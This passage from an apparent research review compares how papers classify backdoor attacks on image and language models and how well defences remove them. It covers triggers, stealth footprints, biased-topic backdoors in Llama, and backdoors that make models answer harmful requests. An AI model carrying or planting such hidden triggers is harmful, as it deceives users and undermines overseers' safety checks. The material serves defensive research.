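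The most serious objection is that categories based on appearance may miss how backdoors work inside the model. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues found that patterns that look different from the training trigger can activate the same backdoor, even after a defence has stopped the original trigger from working. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads share an internal mechanism in language models. If attacks that look different are alike inside the model, a defence that works on the model's internals might stop them all, and sorting them by appearance would hide this.

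Abbasi and colleagues respond by adding a property for how the model represents the backdoor internally. They describe BadNets and Blended as class-wide attacks, in which the model's internal representation of a triggered image falls among those of the target class. WaNet's effect is spread over many layers. This property groups Blended's faint overlay with BadNets' visible square rather than with WaNet's faint warp.

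Identifying a trigger's internal effects requires a trained model, and the same trigger might have different effects in two models. Appearance can be judged before training, and it is what matters to a person inspecting a dataset at that stage. For that purpose, a faint overlay and a faint warp belong together. Only experiments can settle whether grouping triggers by appearance or by internal effect better predicts the results of automated defences.

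## How well published schemes classify the same attacks

A shared categorisation is useful only if different authors put the same attack in the same category. BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA are a good test of this because several papers classify them and their triggers have little in common. BadNets uses a square, Blended a faint overlay, WaNet a warp and SSBA a hidden string of bits.

### Four attacks in five schemes

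Wu and colleagues classify 20 attacks by seven two-way choices, five of which concern the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* labels attacks "universal" (meaning sample-agnostic), "sample-specific" or "invisible", and an attack can have more than one label. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) separates triggers chosen in advance from learned ones, then divides the learned ones by whether every image gets the same pattern. Abad and colleagues, in their study of trigger characteristics, list the settings that earlier papers used. Abbasi and colleagues label each attack by its trigger type and by how the model represents the backdoor.

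| Scheme | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Visible, sample-agnostic, static | Invisible, sample-agnostic, static | Invisible, sample-specific, static | Invisible, sample-specific, dynamic |
| *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage* | Universal | Universal | Invisible | Sample-specific, invisible |
| *Towards Unified Robustness* | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance | Learned, image-specific | Not listed |
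| Abad and colleagues (trigger study) | White or yellow patch | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Patch, class-wide | Blended or transformation, class-wide | Transformation, distributed | Blended, instance-specific |

The schemes agree about BadNets and largely agree about SSBA, but they disagree about Blended and WaNet. Wu and colleagues classify Blended as invisible, while *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage* does not mark it as invisible. Two of the schemes classify WaNet as specific to each image. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage* classifies it as neither universal nor sample-specific, although every attack should fit at least one of those labels.

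The empty boxes in the table may not all mean "no". In a later experiment, the same paper uses Blended to represent universal triggers and WaNet to represent invisible ones. The ticks may therefore mark only each attack's perceived main feature, but the table doesn't make this clear.

Some disagreements come from classifying papers instead of attacks. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues cites the paper that introduced Blended under all four of its trigger types. Each citation has a reason, because the paper contains faint overlays and several experiments with glasses, but a reader looking up "Blended" won't find a single type for it.

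### Five uses of "dynamic"

The term "dynamic" causes the most confusion. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) introduced "dynamic backdoors" for triggers that vary in both pattern and location. Its function for adding a trigger takes an image, a pattern from a set and a location, but neither the pattern nor the location has to depend on the image. An attacker who picks one of ten squares at random and puts it in a random corner is using a dynamic trigger in this sense. Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, also used "static" for a fixed appearance and location, but they meant fixed between training and test images.

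In their 2025 review of defences, Abad and colleagues equate "dynamic" with "sample-specific". The randomly chosen square isn't dynamic by this definition, because the image doesn't affect the choice.

*Towards Unified Robustness* calls learned triggers "dynamic", even those that are the same on every image. One of its examples is TrojanNN, where the attacker optimises the trigger together with the model and uses the same trigger on every image.

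Abbasi and colleagues put dynamic triggers under injection stage, describing them as triggers that the attacker applies only at inference, when the model is in use. But an attacker has to apply almost any trigger at inference to activate the backdoor. The injection stage is supposed to describe when the backdoor enters the model, which happens during training for their main example, the input-aware attack. They also list this attack under dataset poisoning and instance-specific representations.

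Wu and colleagues classify triggers as static or dynamic in one column and as sample-agnostic or sample-specific in another. If static meant the same as sample-agnostic, and dynamic the same as sample-specific, seven of their 20 entries would be contradictory. ReFool, Adap-Blend, BELT and Marksman are sample-agnostic but dynamic, and WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack are sample-specific but static. WaNet's entry makes sense if "static" means that the attacker always applies the same rule, since its displacement field never changes. But LIRA and SSBA should then have the same label, because both use a trained network to compute a faint change for each image, yet Wu and colleagues mark LIRA as static and SSBA as dynamic.

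In their study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues label nine of the attacks in Wu and colleagues' table as static or dynamic. One of the nine is LF, which uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

| Attack | Abad and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, static or dynamic | Wu and colleagues, agnostic or specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Static | Static | Agnostic |
| SSBA | Dynamic | Dynamic | Specific |
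| Input-aware | Dynamic | Dynamic | Specific |
| WaNet | Dynamic | Static | Specific |
| BppAttack | Dynamic | Static | Specific |
| ReFool | Static | Dynamic | Agnostic |
| SIG | Dynamic | Static | Agnostic |
| LF | Dynamic | Static | Agnostic |
| TrojanNN | Dynamic | Static | Agnostic |

The labels match for only three of the nine attacks. If "dynamic" in the first column means "sample-specific", six match, so the word corresponds better to Wu and colleagues' other column than to the one with the same name. TrojanNN would also fit if "dynamic" meant "learned". SIG is harder to explain, because its attacker chooses the stripes in advance and puts the same ones on every image.

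The heading of Abad and colleagues' column, "Trigger Color", may be part of the explanation. A stripe pattern or a warp has no single colour to record, so "dynamic" may have been a convenient entry. In that case, the different labels don't reflect a disagreement about how SIG works, but combining the tables by matching the words would still produce six contradictions.

The definition of "dynamic" also affects claims about how often defences are tested against dynamic triggers. Abad and colleagues' review of defences found only one dynamically generated trigger among the test attacks. Yet it lists SIG among the five most common test attacks, and the earlier study, which shares four authors with the review, classifies SIG as dynamic.

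### Two meanings of "syntactic"

"Syntactic" has a similar problem in work on text. *Hidden Killer* uses it for a sentence template, while *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses it for particular tokens, as opposed to a topic or meaning. The stray string "cf" is syntactic only in the second sense. A sentence template does not clearly fit the second scheme, because it is neither a set of tokens nor a meaning.

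In more than 1,000 evaluations, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* found semantic triggers generally better than syntactic ones at making a model negative about a topic, while both struggled to make it positive. The two syntactic attacks were the Composite Backdoor Attack, which needs several words together, and EmbedX, which optimises a trigger in the model's internal representation of words and then adjusts real tokens to match it. Neither uses the sentence templates that *Hidden Killer* calls syntactic, so a reader who knows the term from that paper might mistake the result for evidence that topics work better than templates.

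The syntactic attacks also used inputs about the chosen topic, with the trigger tokens added. The comparison was therefore between a topic alone and a topic plus particular tokens. Neither meaning of "syntactic" makes this clear.

### How finely BackdoorBench sorts its attacks

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a scheme could be too coarse to be useful. Wu and colleagues' seven two-way columns allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and their 20 attacks fill 15 row patterns. Eleven attacks have a pattern to themselves. The other nine share four patterns:

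- BadNets and TaCT;
- Blended and LF;
- Blind, which plants its backdoor through malicious code, and TrojanNN;
- WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack.

Of the 190 possible pairs of attacks, the table separates 184. Twenty attacks could fill at most 20 combinations, and placing them at random would fill 18 or 19 on average, so 15 is fairly fine sorting. (One of the 15 is not among the 128 at all, because Marksman has ticks for both data poisoning and training control.)

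Much of this detail comes from the columns for labelling and attacker access, which don't describe the trigger. The five trigger columns allow 32 combinations, but the attacks fill only nine. The largest group contains BadNets, TaCT, Blind, TrojanNN and Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. All five have a visible local trigger that is the same on every image, but the table has no column to show that TrojanNN's attacker optimises the pattern while BadNets' attacker chooses one.

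The visibility and coverage columns in Wu and colleagues' table divide the 20 attacks almost identically. All 12 invisible triggers are global, and seven of the eight visible ones are local. The exception is Marksman, which is listed as visible and global. It may belong with the invisible triggers, because it uses a trained network to generate faint ones, and the two columns would then match exactly. The table also marks Marksman as clean-label, but the paper's text uses it as an example of an attack that changes labels, so at least one of those descriptions is wrong.

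Visibility and coverage are different in principle, as Turner and colleagues' faint corner pattern shows. But a researcher who used this table to choose attacks of both kinds could not tell which of the two caused a difference in results.

The table generally separates attacks quite well, but WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack share all seven labels despite working in different ways. WaNet moves pixels according to a fixed field, BppAttack reduces the precision of the colours, and LIRA adds noise that a trained network computes for each image. A defence that looks for coarse shading might therefore detect BppAttack but not WaNet.

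### Measuring stealth instead of labelling it

The label "invisible" usually describes what an attack's designers intended. Abad and colleagues found that only nine of the 183 defence papers they reviewed reported any results on how stealthy the attacks were. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with measurements of the traces ten attacks leave.

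They call a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour a "footprint", and look for footprints in three spaces. In the input space, a footprint is a difference between an image with the trigger and the same image without it. The feature space contains the model's internal representations of images, taken from its second-to-last layer. The parameter space contains the model's weights and channels, and a backdoor may depend on a few unusually sensitive ones.

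The ten attacks include BadNets, Blended, WaNet, BppAttack and Narcissus. The other five are less familiar:

- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between trigger and target class, so that triggered images don't form an obvious group inside the model.
- Grond is a clean-label attack that suppresses overly sensitive channels during training.
- DFST uses a style filter as its trigger.
- DFBA edits a trained model directly, without any training data, and puts the backdoor in a single channel of each layer.

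Tajalli and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their main results come from ResNet18, a convolutional network, because all ten attacks were available for it. They also tested most of the attacks on VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small. For nine attacks they used two poisoning rates per dataset, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, has no poisoning rate. In total, there are 76 combinations of attack, dataset and rate on ResNet18.

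### Why pixel measures disagree about patches

Tajalli and colleagues used ten measures of the change to the image. The simplest is ℓ₁, the sum of the changes to all the colour values. ℓ₂ squares the changes before adding them and then takes the square root, which gives large changes more weight. ℓ∞ is the largest single change. LPIPS compares how a pretrained network responds to the two images and is meant to reflect perception better than pixel differences do. For three of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

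| Measure | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 13.2 | 230 | 46.5 |
| ℓ₂ | 2.84 | 4.92 | 1.42 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.811 | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| LPIPS | 0.0044 | 0.0483 | 0.0043 |

BadNets has the smallest footprint of the three by ℓ₁ and by far the largest by ℓ∞. Both rankings are valid, because ℓ₁ adds up all the changes and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. In a simplified example, a 3 × 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes 27 of the image's 3,072 colour values (1,024 pixels with three values each). If each changes by 0.5, the patch has an ℓ₁ of 13.5 and an ℓ∞ of 0.5. An overlay that changes all 3,072 values by 0.075 has an ℓ₁ of about 230 and an ℓ∞ of 0.075. The patch is therefore about 17 times smaller than the overlay by ℓ₁ but nearly seven times larger by ℓ∞.

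These results don't fit the usual labels well. Blended, which Wu and colleagues list as invisible, has a larger footprint than BadNets on every measure except ℓ∞, nine of the ten. BadNets' visible square and WaNet's invisible warp have almost equal LPIPS scores. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge that their input measures are imperfect proxies for human perception, and a tiny square with sharp edges may be obvious to people even if it hardly changes an average. But the measurements give a reason to doubt the label for Blended, whose images people usually picked out in Nguyen and Tran's study.

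The measurements also show differences between attacks that Wu and colleagues label the same way. On CIFAR-10, the average squared change to a colour value is about eight times larger for WaNet than for BppAttack.

A footprint also depends on which images the tester measures. Narcissus uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training, so on CIFAR-10 its largest change to a colour value rises from 0.063 to 0.188. DFBA's trigger has a fixed size, so its average squared change is about one-sixth as large on Imagenette's 80 × 80 images as on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. Classifying a trigger only as "visible" or "invisible" leaves out both differences.

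### Footprints inside the model

The main question in the feature space is whether triggered images form a separate group from clean ones. A common measure, the silhouette score, treats all poisoned samples as one group. This can mislead for WaNet, whose poisoned samples split into subgroups by original class. These subgroups may be far apart, which lowers the score whether or not they overlap with the target class.

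Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduced a measure that compares each subgroup with the target class separately:

CDBI = the average, over original classes p, of [ S(target) + S(p) ] / M(target, p).

S is a group's spread, the average distance of its points from its centre, and M is the distance between the two centres. If the spreads are 2 and 3, the value is 0.5 when the centres are 10 apart and 2 when they are 2.5 apart. A higher value means more overlap and a smaller footprint.

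In the parameter space, one existing measure, UCLC, estimates how strongly each channel can affect later layers. Another, TAC, records how much a channel's activity changes when the trigger is present. A channel can be influential without responding to the trigger, or respond to it without much influence, so Tajalli and colleagues combine the two:

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC.

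Dividing by the clean model's response matters because a large change to an image will affect any model, with or without a backdoor. But TUP understates a backdoor that uses a single channel, because it averages over all the channels of one layer. For example, DFBA has by far the largest UCLC and TAC on CIFAR-10, yet its TUP is 10.2, compared with 16.2 for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate.

### Why no attack is quiet everywhere

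To compare the three spaces, Tajalli and colleagues converted each attack's measurements into percentiles within each dataset and averaged them. On this scale, 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended | Data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Training | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
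| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Training | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Trained model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input space, Adap-Patch in the feature space and Grond in the parameter space. Each attack's designers set out to reduce its footprint in that space. Grond is the most balanced, but even it is near the 42nd percentile in the input space. An earlier review by Abad and colleagues, which shares three authors with this study, described Grond as stealthy in all spaces.

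A plausible reason for the trade-off is that a trigger that barely changes the image can change the output only if some part of the model responds strongly to it. Suppressing sensitive channels, as Grond does, may then require a larger change to the image.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which are +1 if two measures put the attacks in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The average correlation was +0.66 between pairs of input measures and −0.24 between input and parameter measures. But the 76 results come from only ten attacks, so they aren't independent. After allowing for this, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.41 to +0.07, which includes zero. The evidence is firmer that measures agree much more within a space than across spaces, with a gap of 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62).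 A small change to the image is therefore poor evidence of a small change to the model, whether or not reducing one increases the other.

Attacks in the same category can also differ widely. Tajalli and colleagues sort the ten attacks into five families and rate the clean-label family's input footprint as high. That rating fits Narcissus, at 0.89, much better than Grond, at 0.42. DFST and DFBA also share a family, but their input footprints are 0.86 and 0.27.

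### Failed attacks and unstable measurements

A backdoor that the model learned poorly will also have little effect on its features. Adap-Patch's success rate was at least 60% in only two of its eight ResNet18 configurations, and it was about 3% on CIFAR-100 at a 0.3% poisoning rate. Its effect on the features might therefore have been small because the model hadn't learned the backdoor well.

Tajalli and colleagues removed all configurations with an ASR below 60%, and then all those below 80%. Neither step changed which attack had the smallest footprint in each space, but the stricter threshold left only one configuration each for Adap-Patch and Grond. The researchers then retrained both attacks in those configurations 14 more times with different random seeds and target classes. In every run, Adap-Patch had a smaller feature footprint than all 28 comparison models by the silhouette score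 and CDBI, and Grond had a smaller parameter footprint by UCLC and TUP. Their values overlapped with the others on DSWD, a third feature measure, and on TAC. The results for these two attacks are therefore repeatable, but they depend partly on the measure.

Some measurements varied considerably between training runs of the same attack. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its footprints were smaller in the two runs with a weaker backdoor. UCLC's rankings of four attacks were essentially unrelated from one seed to the next, while TUP's ranking was the same every time.

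Feature-space rankings on VGG16 were similar to those on ResNet18, but the match was much weaker on ViT-Small, where several attacks largely failed. WaNet's ASR fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1% on ViT-Small, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. There are no parameter results for ViT-Small because UCLC and TAC rely on convolutional channels.

### What the measurements cannot rank

Tajalli and colleagues say repeatedly that their results are not a ranking of attacks. Five of the attackers can only poison data, four control training and one edits a finished model. An attacker with more access has more ways to reduce an attack's footprint. Grond's low parameter score therefore doesn't make it a better attack than Blended, whose attacker has no control over training.

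The poisoning rates differ too. WaNet and BppAttack needed a rate of 2% on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.3%, because models had trouble learning their faint triggers from fewer samples. The clean-label attacks could not reach 5% on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, because the target class has too few images.

The scores also don't combine into a reliable overall ranking. When Tajalli and colleagues removed the weaker backdoors, the ranking based on a composite of the three spaces changed more than the ranking based on any single space. They recommend reporting at least one measure from each space for any broad claim of stealth, along with the ASR, poisoning rate and threat model.

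A defender who has found a suspicious model and wants to classify its backdoor also can't make most of these measurements. UCLC needs only the model's weights, but all the others require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned samples, which a defender usually doesn't have.

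## Whether trigger type predicts defence results and changes inside the model

The third premise behind a shared categorisation was that attacks in the same category behave alike against the same defence. Testing this requires running several kinds of trigger against several defences under the same conditions, and papers introducing a new defence rarely include such a comparison.

### What 183 defence papers tested

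Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, all but two of them from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Most papers tested one to five attacks, most often BadNets and Blended. The attackers usually changed the labels of the poisoned samples, and Abad and colleagues describe the triggers as typically visible. Whether the triggers count as visible depends on the categorisation, because Wu and colleagues class Blended as invisible. Only nine papers report the stealth measurements that could settle the question.

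About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

The review reports that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion says that 73% were tested only on those datasets. The conclusion is probably mistaken, because the review also finds that most papers used three datasets, so most can't have been limited to these two.

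About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported an ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. The ASR means little without clean accuracy, because a defence can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model.

### Five triggers against the same defences

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using 15 defences at their default settings. They used four model architectures, poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and five attacks. Four of these are BadNets, Blended, WaNet and Narcissus. The fifth, AdvDoor, adds the same adversarial perturbation to every image. Without a defence, the average ASR varied across the four architectures as follows:

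| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | about 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended | about 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| WaNet | 54–100% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| AdvDoor | 3–6% | 96–100% | under 1% |
| Narcissus | under 1% | 47–84% | under 2% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so the comparison of defences on those datasets covers only the other three triggers.

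On MNIST, the choice among those three made little difference. The two best defences were NAD, which repairs a trained model, and PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training. Both consistently left an ASR of roughly 10% to 18% and a clean accuracy of 92% to 99%.

The trigger mattered much more on CIFAR-100. Against what the review calls localised or additive triggers, NAD and PDB cut the ASR to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to remove. AIBD and Metasift lowered the ASR on the hard triggers, but clean accuracy fell below 10%. Trap and Replace gave the most usable result against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

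Narcissus accounts for much of the difference on CIFAR-100, but it was missing from the MNIST comparison because it didn't work there. Because the two comparisons used different sets of triggers, they don't show that trigger type matters more on harder datasets.

Narcissus also differs from BadNets in more than its trigger. It is a clean-label attack, so its poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 can't exceed 1%, while the dirty-label attacks used rates of up to 20%. Its success against NAD and PDB could come from the optimised trigger, the correct labels or the smaller number of poisoned samples. Testing a BadNets square with correct labels and the same poisoning rate would help separate these explanations.

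The attacks also differ in ASR before any defence is applied. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's ASR was below 48% on every architecture, compared with at least 97% for BadNets. If a defence reduces both to 1%, it has lowered BadNets' ASR by about twice as many percentage points as WaNet's.

Some results don't follow a simple order of difficulty. BadNets is the simplest of the five attacks, but it still had an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 after one clustering defence. The review concludes that small, local triggers are easier to detect and that "high-visibility" ones are harder. BadNets' square is both small and highly visible, so visibility alone is a poor predictor of how hard a trigger is to detect.

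### How ImageNet-1K swamped the differences

On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences failed whatever the trigger. Metasift was the exception, with an ASR of at most 0.7% and a clean accuracy of about 71% against all three working attacks. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift left models with a clean accuracy of only 12.6% even when there was no backdoor to remove.

NAD, one of the two best defences on the smaller datasets, left models with a clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. A model can reach that by giving the same answer to every image, since there are 1,000 classes. NAD's average ASR was 50% even with no poisoned data. Plausibly, each damaged model gave a single answer, which happened to be the attacker's target in half of the runs. The 50% therefore does not measure how well a backdoor survived.

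The one remaining difference between triggers was with BadExpert, which kept clean accuracy at about 77% and failed to stop BadNets and Blended but did better against WaNet. This comparison excludes PDB because it didn't finish within ten hours.

The poisoning rate also had a large effect. On CIFAR-100, averaged over triggers and architectures, the ASR after Metasift rose from 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68.3% at 20%. For Spectral Signatures, which filters out suspicious training samples, it rose from 41.4% to 95.3%. For more than half of the defences, the ASR also varied widely over ten runs with the same trigger, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. A small difference in ASR between two triggers, each tested in a single run, may therefore be due to chance.

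The results followed a clearer pattern for the three tools that look for backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The distinction between local and global triggers didn't predict the outcome, since BadNets changes a corner of the image and AdvDoor changes the whole image. Both attacks use the same trigger on every image and change the labels. The review lists Narcissus as sample-specific and clean-label, so either property could explain why the tools missed it.

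### Word-level and meaning-level triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison for text, testing two attacks with word triggers and three with topic triggers. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and the payload was a negative answer. All the main tests used the open model Llama-2-7b-chat.

Another language model scored the negativity of each answer, from 0 for none to 1 for extreme. These scores measure tone and aren't success rates. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

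The researchers then applied two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect model and replaces words that are much more probable under the suspect model than under the clean one. The table shows scores averaged over the three topics and four poisoning rates from 5% to 100%, for attacks that trained on the biased answer alone.

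| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Topic triggers have the higher average without a defence, mostly because of Virtual Prompt Injection. That attack trained on answers from GPT-4, while the other four used answers from the Llama model itself. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that better training text explains the attack's lead. If so, the lead is not due to the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning also used a topic trigger and scored no higher than the word-level attacks.

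The score for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is also doubtful. Its most negative result, 0.61 for Biden at a 5% poisoning rate, came from a model that scored 0.21 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original model scored 0.46, and guessing among the four options would give about 0.25. Some of the negativity may therefore come from damage to the model. Without the Biden results, the attack's average falls to about 0.23, close to the averages for the word-level attacks.

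The researchers had expected topic triggers to resist removal because their effects might be spread more widely through the model, but CROW's results don't support this as a general rule. Only Virtual Prompt Injection stayed strongly negative. The other two topic attacks kept lower scores than EmbedX, a word-level attack. But CROW did more damage in removing those two, leaving average MMLU scores of 0.32 and 0.29, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for the other three attacks.

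With CleanGen, all five attacks ended at 0.13 or 0.14, so trigger type did not predict the result. The test favoured the defender because CleanGen's clean model was the same Llama model the attackers had started from.

### Trigger-activated change

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how similar the effects of different triggers are inside a language model.

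As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers, from NTT and Tohoku University, recorded the activations at the last token of a prompt with the trigger and at the last token of the same prompt without it. They subtracted one from the other and averaged the difference over 50 prompts. For layer ℓ and trigger function T, this gives the trigger-activated change:

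TACₗ(T) = the average over prompts x of [ hₗ(T(x)) − hₗ(x) ],

where hₗ(x) is the list of activations for prompt x. Subtracting removes much of what the prompt itself contributes. Tajalli and colleagues used the same name for the amount by which a channel in an image model changes. Iwahana and colleagues were interested in the direction of the change, so they compared triggers by cosine similarity:

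sim = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a and b are the changes for two triggers. The result is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With only two activations, changes of (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, because the second is just twice the first. Changes of (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real layers have thousands of activations, and two random directions in such a large space almost always have a similarity close to 0.

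The triggers tested were two inserted strings, two writing styles (Biblical and Shakespearean) and two sentence structures. Every backdoor had the same payload, which was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a string and a style, had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. The early layers varied more, which makes sense because a strange word and a Shakespearean sentence are very different inputs. Trigger type therefore predicts some of the change inside a model, but much of that change is common to all three types.

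Each measurement came from a model that had learned both backdoors together. A model learning two triggers for the same payload may reuse one mechanism rather than develop a second, so two models with one backdoor each might show less similarity.

### Removing one backdoor by way of another

If backdoors share a mechanism, a defender could weaken an unknown one by training against a known one. Iwahana and colleagues tested this by planting a "dummy" backdoor triggered by inserting the word "BadMagic", then training the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the word. They never used the attacker's trigger in this training.

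The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B for three unknown triggers, together with three of the defences they used for comparison.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% | 92.93% | 77.78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% | 87.88% | 24.24% |
| CROW | 75.76% | 90.91% | 76.77% |
| BEEAR | 8.08% | 58.59% | 16.16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% | 7.07% | 2.02% |

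Trigger type made a large difference to how well some defences worked. Fine-tuning on refusals removed most of the sentence-structure backdoor but hardly affected the style backdoor. BEEAR, which searches for a change in activations that imitates the backdoor, also did poorly against the style backdoor. Its lowest ASR was on the random-string model, whose helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor worked on all three types, with little loss of helpfulness on this model. These results come from single runs on 99 prompts, so 1.01% is one prompt and the gap between 1.01% and 7.07% is six prompts.

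A further experiment used inserted strings as triggers for both backdoors but gave them different payloads. The dummy backdoor now made the model begin its answer with an insult, while the unknown one still made it answer harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's ASR from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, and had no effect on Mistral. In these experiments, removing a dummy with the same payload and a different trigger type weakened the unknown backdoor much more than removing one with the same trigger type and a different payload.

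This suggests that the payload determines much of the mechanism, but the weaker result may have another cause. The researchers removed the original dummy by training the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas they removed the insult by training it to answer harmless requests politely, which doesn't teach it to refuse anything. Refusal training can't fully explain the first result, because fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy did much worse, but it could explain part of the gap between the two experiments.

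### Features shared across payloads

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* looks for overlap between backdoors with different payloads. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature may correspond to something more specific than a single activation does, such as a subject or a tone.

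Iwahana and colleagues compared two prompts in one model. Here the researchers gave the same triggered prompts to two models, one with the backdoor and one without. For each feature i they calculated the average shift:

Δᵢ = the average over triggered prompts of [ zᵢ(backdoored model) − zᵢ(clean model) ],

where zᵢ is the feature's strength. They kept the ten features with the largest shifts for each of three backdoors on Qwen3-8B. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, another made it produce a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it withhold help unless the user gave a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of these. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so two random sets of ten would share 0.0015 features on average. Chance is not a realistic explanation.

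To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers weakened them one at a time on triggered prompts. The table shows the percentage reduction in ASR from weakening each of three of the five features, for four backdoors that were not used to select the features.

| Backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Feature 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 44 | 100 | 0 |
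| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 79 | 81 | 14 |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mislabels sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42 | 5 | 22 |

Strengthening a feature could also produce the payload without a trigger. Weakening feature 3459 had almost no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, but strengthening it produced the wrong label on 89% of clean prompts. No single feature controlled every backdoor, so "shared" here means that the backdoors use overlapping sets of features.

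The last two rows have the same payload but differ in how the attacker planted the backdoor. In the final row, the attacker changed the model's weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. The most effective feature reduced the ASR by 42% in that row, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned version.

The gap was wider when the researchers used features to detect triggered prompts. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best feature scored 0.846 for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and 0.523 for the edited one. A categorisation by trigger and payload would not show this difference unless it also recorded how the attacker planted the backdoor.

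Transfer to edited weights was weak, and the researchers planted all the other backdoors by fine-tuning with broadly the same method and settings. Some of the shared features may therefore reflect that training rather than the backdoors themselves. Running the same comparison on a model fine-tuned with clean data would show which features shift without any backdoor.

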